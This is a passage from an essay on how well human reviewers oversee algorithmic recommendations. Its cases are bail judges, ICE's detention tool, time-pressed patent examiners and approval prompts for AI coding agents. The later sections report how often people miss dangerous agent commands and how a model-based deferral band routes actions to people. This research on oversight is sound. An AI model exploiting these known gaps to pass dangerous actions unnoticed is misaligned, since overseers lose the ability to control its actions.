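Unrelated cases also influenced the worse judges. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they released other defendants less often, by up to about 12 percentage points, while the better judges did not, according to a graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study. A caseworker who has just seen a fraud in the news might likewise be stricter with the next borderline application.

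The result depends on estimates of how people who stayed in jail would have behaved if released, and on the assumption that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, which is the only aim the law in this city gives them. The findings were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to identify the best 10% and let only them override.

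The study is also less discouraging for the housing office than it looks. These judges had little chance to learn anything new, because they usually decided from a written report before hearings that lasted less than five minutes. A caseworker who can phone an employer has a much better source of private information. The judges also decided every case, not just the borderline ones.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li similarly found that hiring managers who more often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees, as cited by Angelova and colleagues.

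Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendant misconduct hardly changed. In another natural experiment, Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice may face less blame if that person commits a crime. That protection matters most in borderline cases, where the judge's other reasons for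 preferring one decision are weakest.

### An immigration tool that stopped recommending release

Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a tool with something like a deferral band, the Risk Classification Assessment, to help decide whom to detain while their deportation cases continue. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) describes how the tool combines database records and interview answers into ratings of flight risk and danger to the public. It could recommend detention without bond, detention with a bond amount, or release, or it could leave the decision to a supervisor. A supervisor also made the final decision when the tool gave a recommendation.

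Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention* gives figures from a 2015 government review. In its first year, the tool made no recommendation in nearly 20% of cases, and officers overrode nearly 22% of its decisions. After ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, the override rate fell to 7.6%.

ICE had changed the tool, so overrides may have dropped even though officers were deciding exactly as before. If an agency adjusts its software to recommend what staff already do, overrides disappear without any change in how carefully staff review. The drop therefore isn't enough to show that officers trusted the tool more or had grown careless. The figures also don't show what supervisors decided in the cases left to them, so we can't tell from them whether the referrals led to better decisions.

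In 2015, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend bond, and in 2017 it removed the option to recommend release. By 2019, ICE was detaining nearly every migrant without bond, whatever their risk rating. Outsiders did not know how the scoring worked until *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) published it.

The 2017 change was sudden enough to serve as a natural experiment. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* estimates that the change cut releases from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Officers could still release anyone they chose, but they overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before. Supervisors, the second human check, became more likely to overrule officers who decided on release, according to the same paper. So for about half the people whom ICE would previously have released, the outcome depended on whether the software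 could recommend release.

An influx of riskier people is unlikely to explain such an abrupt fall. The Intercept (2020) quotes a lawsuit about ICE's New York office, in which the plaintiffs argued that releases there should have risen after 2017 because more of the people arrested qualified.

Koulish and Evans conclude that ICE used the tool to legitimise detention instead of limiting it. They blame both the changes to the algorithm and officers who used detention as punishment. The risk ratings were also a poor guide for supervisors, because most people with a "high" flight risk got that rating automatically for being in a fast-track deportation procedure. These people included asylum seekers with family in the country and good reasons to attend their hearings.

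Planted errors might not have exposed this problem, because an agency that wants to detain people could count every detention as correct. A blind review would have revealed more. If, for example, officers who never saw a recommendation released 10% of people and those who saw one released 5%, the difference would have shown the tool's influence.

### Patent examiners with less time

Reviewers can also rubber-stamp decisions because they run out of time. The fatigue models described earlier assume that people get worse as the day goes on, but a heavy caseload leaves less time for every case, even in the morning. The Polish clerks had about five minutes for each interview, but they all had similar workloads, so the effect of workload is hard to measure.

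The US patent office provides a better test. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, and each promotion cuts the hours they are allowed by 10% to 15%. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed individual examiners as they were promoted, using data on more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Within each technical group, examiners generally receive applications at random, so promoted examiners don't get easier ones.

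Frakes and Wasserman found that as patent examiners' time per application fell by roughly half over several promotions, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They were also less likely to reject an application as obvious, a decision that takes especially long because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. A junior examiner told consultants hired by the patent office in 2010, "I'm essentially fighting for my life".

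The additional patents seem to have been weaker. Their inventors were less likely to obtain patents for the same inventions in Europe and Japan, where the rules are similar but the offices spend more on each application.

Time pressure led to more approvals because, by law, an examiner who can't state grounds for rejection has to grant the patent. Overworked reviewers elsewhere may also choose whichever decision needs the least justification. If the housing office requires written reasons for refusals but not for approvals, a backlog will probably lead to more approvals. If it requires them only for overrides, a backlog will make caseworkers follow the software more often.

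Promoted examiners also have more experience, which might itself change their decisions. Frakes and Wasserman could partly separate the effects of experience and time, because examiners reach each grade after different numbers of years and some pay rises don't affect their time. But Frakes and Wasserman warn that this is very difficult, especially at lower grades. The examiners also had no machine's recommendation to approve, so the study shows how a shortage of time affects review in general.

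### When only hard cases reach the reviewer

Kiro, Amazon's agent, now offers an optional deferral band in place of frequent permission prompts. Users' own rules still decide many actions. For the rest, a language model approves actions it judges safe, blocks those it judges unsafe, and asks the user when it can't decide. In a week of use by Amazon's staff, the model reviewed about 30% of actions and passed about 2% of those to a person. That is roughly 6 prompts per 1,000 actions, compared with 158 per 1,000 in the earlier sample of Kiro sessions, although the two groups of users may have worked differently.

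People should find it easier to take six prompts seriously than 158. Giri and Raina report how often the new system prompts people, but that doesn't show whether people now read the prompts. If they do, the approval rate should fall well below 97%, because the remaining prompts are for actions the model couldn't judge. An approval rate is much more informative in a queue of hard cases. At the housing office, a manager who approves 95% of recommendations across all files may be doing a good job, but one who approves 95% in the borderline band leaves at least 35 errors uncorrected in every 100 files.

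People may also be more alert when they expect to find problems. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), players of a browser game approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players missed a third of them. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands when each tester saw only one in a long session. The frequency of threats probably explains some of this difference, but the players also knew that the point of the game was to spot threats, and the two groups saw different commands.

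Expecting trouble can also lead reviewers to block safe commands. While 35% of players caught every threat, only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. At the housing office, the equivalent error would be wrongly refusing an applicant.

Hard cases take longer, too, and workload targets often don't reflect this. Suppose 800 of the housing office's 1,000 files take a caseworker 3 minutes each and the other 200 take 30 minutes each. The average is 8.4 minutes. If the office automates the easy files but keeps a target of 8.4 minutes per file, caseworkers will have less than a third of the time they need for each remaining file. A manager comparing files completed per day might even think staff had become slower.

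Routing makes some of the tests harder to run. To plant errors in a queue of borderline files, the office needs borderline files with known answers, such as old ones that an audit later settled. Obvious mistakes would stand out, and the measured catch rate would be too high. The office should also expect more disagreement in a blind second review, because even careful reviewers disagree more often about hard files.

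Reviewers may also lose skills they used to practise on ordinary cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that they regularly work without the machine and that the organisation measure how many planted faults they catch unaided.

### Legal requirements and Green's objection

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, people can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those that help decide who receives public benefits. These systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse the output. Organisations must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence,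 training and authority. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems like the housing office's, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed more solely automated decisions since 5 February 2026, with tighter limits for sensitive data. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Human review exempts an organisation from these duties only if it is "meaningful", which excludes rubber-stamping.

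Neither the AI Act nor the UK Act sets a minimum catch rate or a minimum time per case, so an organisation could describe its human review convincingly without ever testing it. In a 2022 article on government algorithms, Green argues that oversight rules of this kind do harm. Green compared 41 government policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies ask. Requiring a human reviewer then makes a flawed tool look acceptable and shifts the blame for errors from the agency and the vendor to the member of staff who signed off the decision.

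ICE's tool fits this argument closely. A supervisor always made the final decision and was formally able to release anyone, but that power did little to offset the removal of the release recommendation.

Supporters of human review can reply that Green's evidence concerns review as agencies usually practise it, with little time, poor information and a recommendation already on the screen. Some reviewers do better. A tenth of the bail judges beat the algorithm, and Allegheny's hotline screeners often resisted scores that were too low. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a framework that sets conditions for effective oversight, such as access to the relevant information and a real intention to do the job, but adds that nobody has shown that meeting them is enough. Its author also audited their own approval queue, built specifically to reserve certain decisions for people, and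 found that it had failed.

Green would still allow human review, but he proposes that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to show that the tool is suitable and that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the agency's case and reject it. The supporters' conditions would require much the same evidence, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about who must produce it and what happens when the results are bad. Anthropic handed most of the approvals to software after measuring a catch rate of 13.6%. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its test gives little reason to think they would catch a dangerous change if the request looked like all the others.
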